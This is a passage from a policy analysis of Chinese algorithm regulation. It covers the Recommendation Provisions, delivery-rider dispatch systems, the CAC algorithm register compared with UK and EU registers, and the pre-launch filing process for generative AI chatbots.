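Under Article 31, a regulator first warns the company and orders it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend updates to the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Huld (2021), in *China’s Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, called that sum insignificant for large technology companies. Meituan, China's largest food-delivery company, took in more than 100,000 yuan every ten seconds in 2024. Suspending updates is the stronger threat, because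 a news or video feed with nothing new would soon lose its audience.

For the duties marked "No", Article 32 refers regulators to other laws, which vary widely in the protection they give. Price discrimination can also breach the Personal Information Protection Law, which carries far larger fines than the Provisions. A complaint about riders' pay falls under labour law, which mainly protects employees. Many riders have no employment contract, so the Provisions are weakest for them, even though the software controls their working day most closely.

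Companies can be fined for breaking the off-switch rule, but Article 17 lets them choose the design. A company can offer a feed that ignores personal characteristics or let users turn recommendation off, and the article sets no standard for what remains. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* is a translation of a March 2022 article by Xiong Jie, an IT professional who tried the new switches. Xiong needed some time to find them, even though he was looking for them. After he turned off personalisation on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, its main page showed at most three new items a day. It repeated old answers and took nothing from the site's own list of popular questions. Xiong suspected that Zhihu was deliberately making the feed poor to get users to switch back. One person's rough count can't prove intent, but the popular list was an obvious source of material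 and needed no personal data. He suggested that regulators consider requiring users' express permission before any personalisation.

### From draft to final text

The 2021 draft, which Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021) translated under the same title, set a maximum fine of 30,000 yuan, less than a third of the final figure, and gave enforcement mainly to the CAC. The industry ministry, the police ministry and SAMR co-wrote the final version, and SAMR's influence probably explains a new Article 15 against using algorithms to obstruct rivals. The drafters also added the protections for older users and specified workers' pay and rest, where the draft had mentioned only their "rights and interests".

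Other duties became weaker:

- The draft banned "discriminatory or biased" user tags, and the final text does not.
- The draft let users revise their tags as well as delete them.
- A user whom an algorithm seriously affected could have demanded an explanation and a remedy. Now the company must explain and "bear related liability according to the law".
- The draft's explicit ban on companies favouring their own products in rankings disappeared.
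- Companies would have had to keep logs of their recommendation services for at least six months. The final Article 28 requires them to keep network records "according to the law", with no period of its own.

Under the draft, a company could be fined for failing to promote mainstream content on its front page, but not for failing to provide an off switch. The final text penalised the missing off switch instead. Regulators already had other ways to make a company change its front page, including the licence it needs to carry news, so a small fine would have added little. The change therefore does not mean that the state had come to care more about user choice than about content.

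### Why some duties are hard to test

A duty becomes testable when an inspector can name something to measure, a level that counts as a breach, and a way to show that the algorithm caused it. The duty to offer an off switch for recommendations comes close to meeting this standard, because an inspector can count the taps needed to reach the switch, turn recommendations off and compare the two feeds. Price discrimination is harder to test but manageable. An inspector can order the same meal at the same moment from two accounts with different histories and compare the totals. The dispute is then over whether any difference is "unreasonable", since a discount for new customers is also a difference in price.

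Addiction fails on all three counts. Time spent is easy to measure, but someone who watches videos for three hours may be compulsive or may be ill in bed. The Provisions set no threshold. Cause is the worst problem, because a feed is supposed to show people what they like. The Diplomat, in a commentary on the draft, said a hostile reading of "addictive" could cover the entire business of apps such as Kuaishou, whose main screen is an endless scroll. It added that a feed's results change constantly, so an inspector often can't reproduce what a user saw last week. Xiong compared this with checks on banned content, where one surviving post shows that the check failed. The effects of recommendation appear only in statistics covering many users over a long period.

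A workable test would therefore need an experiment. The company would give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the feed, and the regulator would compare, for instance, how many teenagers were still watching after midnight. Large platforms routinely run such experiments to increase viewing. But the regulator would have to ask for them, understand them and choose a limit, and Article 8 provides for none of this.

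Promoting approved content is a different problem because the state wants people to watch it, which depends on the audience. A regulator could easily count the official items on a front page, but a company could just as easily put them in fixed slots that most people scroll past. What counts as approved also shifts with politics. Huld lists patriotic and family-friendly stories as typical "positive" content and extravagance and excessive adoration of celebrities as the opposite, but a company must guess where a particular video falls. Article 11 also calls for manual intervention in hot-search lists, while Article 14 bans interventions that influence public opinion. An employee who moves a topic up the list may be obeying one article or breaking the other, depending on the topic. No technical test can settle that, so companies have good reason to ask the regulator first, which gives officials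 much more influence than the fine alone would.

### Worked example: a delivery dispatch system

When a delivery app offers a rider an order, allows 35 minutes and pays 4 yuan, the company's main duty comes from Article 20, which covers the assignment, the time limit and the pay. The company must also publish a broad account of how the system works (Article 16), explain decisions with a major effect, such as closing the rider's account (Article 17), handle complaints (Article 22) and regularly review the model (Article 8). Article 21 protects the customer from an unfair delivery fee. The off switch in Article 17 hardly suits riders, because a rider who turned off dispatch would get no orders. If the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also file the algorithm with the regulator.

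Article 28 obliges the company to give inspectors data and technical help, though a breach of that duty carries no fine under the Provisions either. To judge whether the system meets Article 20, an inspector would have to ask for something like this:

| Subject | Data an inspector needs | A change on paper that may leave riders no better off |
|---|---|---|
| Order allocation | Every order offered, refused or reassigned; how many orders the rider already carried; any score that affects priority | Stop fining riders who refuse orders, but offer them fewer |
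| Deadlines | Time allowed per order, real route and location trace, weather, and a dated log of changes to the formula | Add time for red lights, but shorten the base time |
| Pay | Each rider's base pay, bonuses and deductions, set against hours online | Raise the rate per order, but cut the bonus |
| Penalties and appeals | Each deduction, the evidence, who reviewed it, for how long, and the result | Add a human reviewer who approves nearly every automated decision |
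| Rest | Time online, time on orders, and time between log-off and return | Limit only the hours spent on orders, and ignore waiting |

A delivery company can offset a rule that stops the clock at red lights by cutting the base time. If a rider has 35 minutes and spends four of them at red lights, the rule extends the limit to 39. The company can then cut the base time to 31 minutes, which gives the rider 35 again, and the app still correctly reports that it added four. The company can also raise the advertised rate per order without raising daily pay. A rider who delivers forty orders at 4 yuan each and receives a 40-yuan bonus earns 200 yuan a day. If the company raises the rate by an eighth, to 4.50 yuan, and cuts the bonus to 20 yuan, the rider still earns 200.

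An inspector can catch both changes by comparing the minutes allowed per kilometre on the same roads, and net income per hour online, before and after. China's standard for electric bicycles limits them to 25 kilometres an hour, so if location traces show riders exceeding that as often as before, the extra time probably never reached them. These checks all need data from before the change, so the loss of the draft's six-month rule matters.

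Setting deadlines from ordinary performance can also go wrong. Chinese officials call this principle *suanfa quzhong*, roughly "taking the middle", which means that a platform should not base its targets on the fastest riders. Suppose the median trip on a route takes 34 minutes and the platform makes that the limit. Half the trips would be late, so some riders hurry or run red lights, and by the next review the median has fallen to 31 minutes. A company could follow the principle exactly and still tighten the deadline at every review. To prevent this, someone has to remove trips that involved speeding from the data before calculating the median.

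The labour ministry proposed a rule of this kind on 8 October 2026, in draft measures for platform workers open for comment until 8 November. Southern Metropolis Daily's *首部新就业形态保障规章征求意见，能否让骑手走出算法困境？* (2026) reports that Article 28 would bar companies from using markedly abnormal data, or data from rule-breaking, to set general performance targets. Article 29 would require a person to review the facts before a company stops a rider's orders, closes an account or demands large compensation, except in major emergencies. Scholars who spoke to the newspaper wanted more detail, such as how dispatch calculations should include real travel distances and road closures.

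The draft would also require companies to reply within 48 hours when workers dispute pay, hours, ratings or account bans, according to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026). Companies would have to keep work records for at least two years after a worker leaves, according to National Business Daily's *事关网约配送员、网约车司机、网约货运司机、网络主播权益保障* (2026). Those records would give inspectors much of the history that the Provisions fail to secure. But Sixth Tone reports that penalties would follow existing legislation, so the draft may have the same weakness as Article 32. Analysts quoted in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) expected enforcement problems to limit the draft's effect.

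Article 20 had been in force for more than four years by then. SAMR had issued guidelines on delivery riders earlier, in July 2021. In February 2026 the labour ministry and six other departments gave "administrative labor guidance" to 16 platform and logistics companies, including Meituan, according to Xinhua's *China issues labor guidance for platform firms to protect workers' rights* (2026). In April the Party and the State Council jointly called for tighter oversight of platform algorithms. The earlier measures probably did not achieve what the government wanted, since it kept issuing new ones.

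### What platforms changed and what riders found

The magazine Renwu made dispatch algorithms a national issue in September 2020, before any of these rules. It reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. The sociologist Chen Long worked as a rider in Beijing for more than five months. In a 2020 study, he argued that the software collected riders' data to direct them and gradually weakened their will to resist, and that riders ended up helping to manage themselves.

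Platforms have since announced many changes. According to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), delivery clocks began stopping at red lights in parts of Suzhou in late July 2026, and Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD Takeaway later promised trials in Beijing. The CAC says that platforms have reduced or removed penalties for late delivery and now show customers a time range instead of an exact minute. Meituan's research institute says the company has made 11 rounds of disclosures about how it assigns orders and sets prices. In Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), a rider in Tianjin said that a 30-minute deadline had been extended to about 50 minutes because of heavy rain.

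These accounts come from companies, the regulator and a few riders in the state news agency's reports. They show that platforms can change deadlines quickly when they want to, but not whether the average rider now has more time per kilometre. Outsiders have no access to the data needed to find out.

Appeals seem to have improved less. Caijing's *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026) describes a rider in Henan who reached a shop that wasn't accepting delivery orders. He cancelled, and the platform fined him 50 yuan. The platform had a complaints channel, as Article 22 requires, but it rejected his appeal because his evidence did not show the merchant's details, and he still paid the fine.

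The limit on working hours has had a clearer effect. Meituan now logs riders off after 12 hours of deliveries in a day. One rider, Wan Denghui, told Workers' Daily, in *“防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (2026), that he was less tired now, after the app had forced him offline more than 200 times in a little over a year. But the limit doesn't change the pay system, which still rewards very long days like his. Under the labour ministry's guideline on platform workers' rest and pay, working time should also include some allowance for waiting and preparation, and overlapping orders count only once. A rider's day can therefore be much longer than 12 hours if the limit covers only deliveries. One platform's log also leaves out any hours a rider spends on a rival app.

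Research on ride-hailing drivers suggests that a delivery platform could drop its fines and still put much the same pressure on riders by giving priority to those with high scores. Liu Yong, Zhang Ruiqi and Zhou Shaodong (2026), in *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*, did fieldwork with ride-hailing and taxi drivers in Beijing, Wuhan, Zibo and Wuhu. They found that ride-hailing drivers commonly "nurtured" their accounts, putting in extra work to protect the weight the platform gave them, and that their effort and income were persistently mismatched. The fieldwork covered drivers rather than delivery riders, and the study's Marxist theory of labour control shapes its interpretation of the evidence.

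### The EU's rules and the gap in US federal law

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates recommender systems on online platforms. Under Article 27 all but the smallest platforms must state in their terms the main parameters of their recommendations, why those matter, and how users can change them. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

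- Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling.
- Articles 34 and 35 require the company to assess, every year, whether its systems spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, minors or people's health, and then to reduce the risks it finds.
- Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, at the company's expense.
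- Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how an algorithm works and how the company tested it. Researchers who pass a vetting process can obtain internal data to study these risks.

Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. China's Provisions do not require outside audits of algorithms or give researchers a right to the data, though Article 28 allows officials to assess an algorithm.

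The EU handles addiction through risk assessment. The Commission can ask whether a company looked for the harm and acted on what it found, without needing a legal definition of an addictive feed. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendation. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including the time minors spent on the app at night. This approach is much closer to a measurable test than Article 8, but the Commission had to build the case itself, and the company can dispute both the evidence and the link to its design.

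A separate directive on platform work, not the Digital Services Act, covers the dispatch of delivery riders. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, whereas the Chinese draft requires only that a human review the facts.

No US federal statute requires platforms to explain their recommendations or offer a feed without profiling. Members of Congress have proposed requiring such a feed since 2019, in bills called the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, but Congress has not passed one. New York and California have narrower laws against "addictive feeds" for minors, which define a feed as addictive if it uses data about the user to select items. An inspector can check that without measuring anybody's behaviour, but the definition also covers harmless feeds. New York also requires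 sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price.

### Approved content and user choice

The Chinese and European rules are most alike on user choice. Both require a company to explain its main criteria and offer a version without personal profiling, and both let personalisation stay on by default. China's rules go further in some ways, since Article 17 applies to services of any size and lets users delete tags.

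The Chinese and European rules also share a weakness, because both let the company design the alternative feed. In October 2025 a lower court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the unprofiled feed on Facebook and Instagram easy to find and to preserve users' choice of it, after the apps had kept returning them to the profiled one. Xiong had described similar discouragement on Zhihu three and a half years earlier. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, brought the Dutch case. A Chinese user can complain to the regulator under Article 30, but whether anything follows depends mainly on the officials who receive the complaint.

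The regimes differ on content. Articles 6 and 11 of China's rules specify the kind of material companies must show people, whatever those people would choose, and a user who turns off personalisation still gets the front page that Article 11 prescribes. The EU's law contains no duty to promote official values. Its critics, including Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, argue that the duty to reduce risks to elections and public debate pushes platforms to demote lawful opinions. The pressure is real, but the company chooses its own measures, an outside auditor reviews them, and the company can challenge the Commission in court. In the United States, the First Amendment would almost certainly rule out a law like Article 11. The Supreme Court's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* treated a platform's curation of its main feed as protected expression, which could also make it harder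 to defend a law requiring an off switch for personalisation.

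## Building a register of algorithms

A regulator can't investigate an algorithm it doesn't know exists. The Recommendation Provisions therefore require some companies to describe their algorithms in a register, which the CAC opened on 1 March 2022, the day the Provisions took effect. Each successful filing gets a number, which the company must display in its app or on its website along with a link to the published information.

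### Who must file, and by when

Article 24 covers services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capability", but the Provisions define neither phrase. *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, by Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao, quotes examples from an earlier CAC rule on security assessments, including forums, chat groups, short video, live streaming and mini-programs, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can move people to a particular action. It advises companies to read this broadly, because almost any service that supplies information to the public may count. The CAC's first list, the *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), includes a program that predicts when parcels will arrive and another that turns voice messages into text, which supports the broad reading.

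The Provisions, as Toner and colleagues translate them, set four deadlines in working days:

- The company files within 10 days of starting the service.
- The regulator accepts a complete filing, or rejects an incomplete one with reasons, within 30 days.
- The company reports any change to the filed information within 10 days.
- The company cancels the filing within 20 days of closing the service.

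A company that misses its filing deadlines faces the same small fines as one that provides no off switch. If a company used false materials to get its filing number, the regulator must also cancel the filing.

### What the regulator receives

Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compared the Chinese register with a British one. They studied the official rules, templates and manuals for both, and compiled the published entries into a dataset. They did not interview officials or companies, so they could describe the design of the Chinese register better than its daily operation. A company submits three groups of information:

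1. Company information: the business licence, identity documents for the legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm, proof that this person works there, and a signed commitment.
2. Algorithm information: the type, data sources, model design, logic, risk controls and a security self-assessment.
3. Product information: where the algorithm runs, how users reach it, how many people use the product each month, how they can control personalisation, and how the service protects minors.

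The regulator checks the company's identity before it accepts any filing for an algorithm, according to Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

The self-assessment is the most demanding document. The CAC supplies seven templates, all of which cover risk reduction and users' rights. The other topics depend on the type of algorithm, as Pi and colleagues found:

| Type of algorithm | Further topics in the self-assessment |
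|---|---|
| Personalised feeds, search, and rankings | Management of content; diversity of content |
| Content filtering | Management of content |
| Dispatch of work | Evaluation of decisions; model security |
| Generative AI supplied to other companies | Model security; data security |
| Generative AI offered to the public | Management of content; model security; data security |

Only the dispatch template requires the company to evaluate the algorithm's decisions, so a delivery company's self-assessment should contain something about how it allocates orders and sets deadlines. Riders can't check this because the self-assessments are not public.

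China's first list of registered algorithms came out in August 2022, but *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) found no sign that officials had received the code. Screenshots in the register's user manual showed that a company had to name every dataset used to train its model, give the source, and state whether the inputs included biometric or other personal information. It then uploaded the self-assessment as a PDF. This reading fits a Bloomberg report in Caixin's *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022) that the CAC was asking only for basic information at that stage. When the list came out, some observers thought the state had obtained the algorithms themselves. Interconnected's *So which algorithms do the Chinese regulators have* called it the first time a major regulator had gained access to the algorithms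 behind tech products.

The regulator therefore has the company's own account of its system. If a delivery company wrote that it allowed extra time in bad weather, an official would need order records to test the claim.

### Meituan's public entry, field by field

The public sees much less. Meituan's dispatch algorithm is number 9 on the August 2022 list, where each entry takes up one row:

| Field | Meituan's entry | What a reader learns |
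|---|---|---|
| Algorithm name | Meituan delivery dispatch decision algorithm | One name, for what may be many models |
| Type | Dispatch and decision-making | Which self-assessment template applies |
| Company | Beijing Sankuai Technology | The legal entity behind the brand |
| Products | Meituan, Meituan Crowdsourcing and Meituan Rider apps | The filing covers apps for customers and for riders |
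| Main purpose | Estimates the delivery time of each order and matches the order with a rider | Deadlines and allocation, but nothing about pay or penalties |
| Filing number | 110108224236605220011 | See below |
| Remarks | Blank | Nothing |

The first six digits of the number are the official code for Haidian, a district of Beijing, and the next eight appear to identify the company. The digit after that seems to indicate the type of algorithm, since it is 5 in all three dispatch entries on the list and 2 in all 17 entries for personalised feeds. The "22" that follows is presumably the year.

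Companies also publish a longer description under four headings: basic principle, operating mechanism, where they use the algorithm, and purpose. Hema, a grocery chain in the Alibaba group, has published one for its riders, *盒马骑手配送算法原理及信息处理情况说明*. It lists the factors that affect delivery times, such as the number of boxes, the type of order, the weather and the traffic. Hema also promises never to aim for the shortest time or the strictest algorithm, and says new riders get easier orders. But the description doesn't include the weight of each factor, any times in minutes or a worked example, so a rider with a tight deadline can't tell whether Hema followed its own method.

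Some descriptions are more useful. In *高德算法原理说明*, Alibaba's map app, Amap, shows users which menus to open to turn off personalised recommendations. On the first CAC list, Tencent discloses that it uses "intervention strategies" to rank its top news stories, so readers at least learn that popularity alone does not decide the order.

Weibo, a social media platform, is more typical. Sheehan and Du report that it said it ranks popular searches by adding together their search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplying the total by an interaction rate. They remarked that an outsider could almost have guessed this. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, found the published information not much different from what Facebook already disclosed about its feed.

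### From 30 entries to 5,822

The first list had 30 entries from 24 companies, all for consumer services, according to Linklaters' *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed*. Seventeen were personalised feeds and only two were generative. The April 2023 list added 39 algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. One batch in August 2024 added 487.

Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries in the register from 3,787 entities by November 2025. Generative AI services made up 67.3% of the entries, and generative technology supplied to other companies made up another 20.0%. That leaves roughly 740 entries for the feeds, rankings, search engines, filters and dispatch systems that it originally covered.

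Most filers are small, and 76% had only one entry. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23, Baidu with 19, SenseTime with 16 and Xiaobing, a chatbot company that began inside Microsoft, with 14. These five account for less than 2% of the register, but that share doesn't measure how concentrated the industry is, because an entry counts the same whether it has a thousand users or 500 million. Only the CAC can weight entries by the monthly user figures in its files.

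The register does show some developments early. DeepSeek first appeared on it in June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous. Anyone following the register could have learned from the entry that the company was preparing a public service, but not how good the model was.

Generative AI came to dominate the register because the government kept reusing the register for new rules. The 2023 rules on deep synthesis applied the same filing procedure to synthetic media and extended it to companies that supply the technology, as Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* explains. The Generative AI Measures extended the procedure again, and in 2025 the CAC added checks on the labelling of AI-generated content. Pi and colleagues describe this as regulatory scaffolding, a structure that lets officials add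 new duties while they build expertise. Each new rule needs only another template, since companies already have accounts and provincial offices know the procedure.

In 2022, Sheehan and Du expected the register to develop like China's early controls on the internet and social media, which critics often called futile until the state learned enough to tighten them. Before the register, they argued, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". The comparison is plausible, but the growing number of entries shows only that the register has become broader. If officials had learned to ask better questions, the templates would become more specific and more filings would be rejected, but outsiders can't observe either change very well.

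On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the algorithm register's website with a single system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings, which it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The new site allows searches by company, filing name or number, according to the technology news site IT Home (2026). This removes one obstacle for Pi and colleagues, who had to download the CAC's lists as Word documents and combine them by hand. The CAC also keeps a separate list of generative AI services. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had been filed and 955 registered, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

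### Approval or notice?

The Provisions describe something closer to a notice than to the pre-market approval that Pi and colleagues see in the Chinese system. Pi and colleagues write that deploying a service without a number is illegal, but a company has ten working days after launch to file, and the regulator has up to thirty more to answer. The service can therefore lawfully run without a number for up to eight weeks. The CAC took the same view in 2022, when it told companies to file within ten business days of operation, according to TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China's new algorithm rules take effect* (2022). Under Article 25, the regulator must also accept a filing if the materials are complete, and cannot refuse it because the algorithm is harmful.

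Chinese lawyers also disagree about the legal nature of filing. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that the law should treat filing as an "administrative fact", meaning the regulator records information but does not grant permission.

The study's comparison of the two filing procedures helps to resolve the disagreement. It describes the review of ordinary algorithms as a "procedural check" through the online system, and the review of large generative models as substantive, with testing and repeated consultation. The study calls both procedures "approval", but the word fits only the second well.

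App stores can make a notification requirement work more like an approval requirement. Pi and colleagues report that some stores now require an algorithm filing number before they list a new app, so a developer who needs the store must file and wait before launch, even if Article 24 would let it launch first. Stores have enforced China's other entry rules in the same way. The law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) reports that a leading app-store operator said on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the licence required to operate in China.

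Local regulators also treat registration as a condition of launch for some services. Beijing's internet regulator uses registration to "allow" the launch of apps that call an already filed model (*北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）*, 2026).

Neither practice has much effect on an algorithm inside an existing product. Meituan's apps would already be in the stores and have a registration number when it rewrote its dispatch system. A store can check that the number exists but not whether the registration still describes the software. The register therefore works much like an approval process for a new chatbot but like a notification process for a change to a delivery app, although far more people may depend on the delivery app.

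### Vague, subsidised and unchecked filings

Vague entries weaken the duty to update. Weibo could change the weight of every factor in its popular-search formula, and the published description would still be accurate. If Meituan's filing stayed the same through its 11 rounds of disclosures, either the company failed to report changes or the filing was too general to need updating. A regulator could look for such cases by comparing the dates of companies' announcements and filing updates.

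Nobody outside the CAC knows how much of the submitted information it verifies. Pi and colleagues could not establish whether officials test the submissions or are able to. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting with the CAC where ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms using metaphors and simple language. The meeting took place before the register had grown, and the officials may have learned a lot since.

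The number of staff needed to verify filings depends on how closely officials check each one. The register gained about 130 entries a month between March 2022 and November 2025. If an official needs one day to read a filing, six or seven people could keep up. If testing the algorithm takes two weeks, the work would need more than 60 people with technical skills, not counting rechecks of older entries. The CAC shares the work with provincial offices but has not said how many people do it or what they check. Cancelled filings would be better evidence of checking than new ones, since Article 33 requires cancellation when a company has used false materials.

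Local subsidies reward companies for registering even algorithms that hardly anybody uses. Pi and colleagues, citing a 2024 notice from Shenzhen's Nanshan district, report that the city offers up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine under the Provisions. This encourages companies to file, which helps the regulator find them, but the CAC may then have to process a trivial image generator while a major platform's outdated entry waits.

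No source shows how many companies file to collect the subsidy. Subsidy-seeking could explain the large share of companies with a single entry, but so could a young industry full of small firms. The subsidy would probably be the cause if filings clustered in districts that pay it and monthly user figures showed that most of the products had almost no users a year later. A local government could avoid the problem by paying only after a product has kept a minimum number of users for a year.

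### Britain's record and the EU's planned database

The UK register covers the government's own algorithms. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard began in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme for public bodies and became mandatory for central government in February 2024. Pi and colleagues found about 80 records by 2025. Each record describes a tool's purpose, design, data and performance, any human review, and how people can appeal. Users can search the records by organisation, function or stage of deployment.

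A British record tells the public far more about one system than a Chinese entry does. But no outside body verifies the records, and a department that doesn't publish one faces no formal penalty and can still use the tool. Each organisation decides whether a change is large enough to need an update, and has no fixed deadline for making it.

In 2022, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a register entry for DARAT, a tool to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. As of 2025, they had not added the assessment or updated their plans. Pi and colleagues learned that the project was on hold from other sources, including a report by Amnesty International UK. The police were quite open about the design, so better templates would not have helped. Someone needed to ask every six months whether the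 entry was still true. In 2022, a House of Lords committee had recommended regular reviews and some form of penalty.

Article 71 of the EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, including those of private companies. High-risk systems include those used for the credit scoring of individuals and some software that allocates work, but not ordinary news or video feeds, which fall under the Digital Services Act. Companies must register a system before they put it on the market, a stricter rule than China's, which allows ten days after launch. Because the main high-risk duties have been postponed, the database will probably provide little information about private systems before the end of 2027.

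| Register | What a regulator learns | What a researcher learns | What a citizen learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's algorithm register | Data sources, model design, self-assessment and user numbers, as the company reports them | Who files which type of algorithm, and when; little about any one system | Which company is responsible, and a sentence or two on purpose |
| UK record | The same as the public, since no regulator reviews it | Design, data and stated risks of about 80 public-sector tools; nothing on private systems | Why a public body uses a tool, and how to contact it or appeal |
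| EU database (planned) | Which high-risk systems companies offer, and for what use | How high-risk systems spread across countries and sectors, if entries are complete | Whether a listed system exists and who supplies it |

A delivery rider could not learn from any of the three registers how many minutes the software allowed for yesterday's trip or why. The CAC comes closest to finding out, because it can use the filing to identify the company, the product and the person responsible, and then demand the records under Article 28. The British public can read more, but a journalist who finds a mistake in a police record cannot make the police correct it.

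## Approving generative AI services before the public can use them

Companies only have to describe a recommendation algorithm when they file it, but to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public they must also give officials accounts to question the model. In practice, they can't launch until officials accept the answers. Regulators therefore act before the public can use a chatbot, whereas they intervened with Ant and the delivery apps when those systems already had hundreds of millions of users. The written law gives little support for this early control. The April 2023 draft of the Generative AI Measures required an assessment before launch, but the final text doesn't specify when the assessment must happen.

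### From the provincial office to a filing number

One chatbot may need two filings. The first is an entry in the algorithm register. Lawyers call the second the "large model filing". Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and found that the first was largely a formality and the second much harder. Guangzhou's official guide sets out the second in six steps:

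1. The company reports to its provincial cyberspace office and receives a form.
2. It prepares the documents.
3. It assesses the model itself and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If it fails, the company changes the model or the paperwork and resubmits. If it passes, the office sends the file to the CAC in Beijing.
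6. The CAC reviews the file again, runs its own technical evaluation and issues a number, or sends the company back to the start.

The file includes a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the instructions given to data annotators, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company must open some test accounts with its content filter on and others with it off. The unfiltered accounts matter because a company can add a blocked word to its filter in minutes, but the model may still produce the same text whenever a user gets around the filter.

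Lawyers told Bit Wise that a company might retrain its model several times before the CAC was satisfied. Some said the CAC used outside testers, but nobody could name them. All agreed that officials cared most about content. A company can't formally fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. It may therefore never receive a refusal it could challenge.

An app built on a filed model needs only registration. For example, a travel agency that builds an assistant on Alibaba's Qwen would normally register it with the local office, which issues a launch number. The agency does not need its own safety assessment report. If it redeveloped the model itself, it would need a filing. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor of compliance materials, estimates that registration takes two to three months and filing takes three to six.

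Article 17 of the Measures requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to file their algorithms under the Recommendation Provisions. The article does not mention test accounts, provincial testing or registration, and the Recommendation Provisions let a company file after launch. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline consultation and testing. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said practice had started first and formal law-making might follow.

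Regulators may have called the process "filing" for a legal reason. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry's own rules can't create a new licence, so an explicit licensing system would have required action by the legislature or the State Council. Scholars disagree about how strict the process is. Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many AI firms merely had to register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan's account for chatbots open to the public.

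### How many services have passed

The table gives the CAC's latest count, for 31 October 2026. The earlier counts come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* for 2024 and AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (2026) for June 2026.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
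| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 64 a month after June 2026. Registrations sped up more, from about 28 a month to 89. The CAC's 2026 campaign against unfiled services probably pushed some companies to apply. Officials may also have moved work to registration, the lighter route. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering limiting the full process to riskier models.

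Local subsidies are another reason to apply, as with the algorithm register. A compliance guide, *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), lists dozens of local rewards. Beijing's economic development zone pays a company 1 million yuan for a newly filed model, and Wuhan's Hongshan district pays 1 million yuan for each model, up to 2 million yuan a year.

These totals can't show how strict the process is, since the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the technology outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed filing. But research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to launch them.

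### What the draft demanded and the final text dropped

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, and the final Measures appeared three months later. The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023).

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
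|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public | Services to the public; explicitly excludes research, development and use that the public can't access |
| Assessment | Every provider submits one to the CAC before serving the public | Only services that can shape opinion or mobilise people; no stated timing |
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
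| Training data | Be able to guarantee that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Bad output | Retrain within three months to stop it recurring | Stop it, remove it, retrain and report, with no deadline for retraining |
| User identity | Require users' real identity | No such clause |
| Profiling | No profiling from what users type | No such clause; no collection of unnecessary personal information |
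| Addiction | Prevent it among all users | Prevent it among minors |
| Penalties of its own | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension; no fine |

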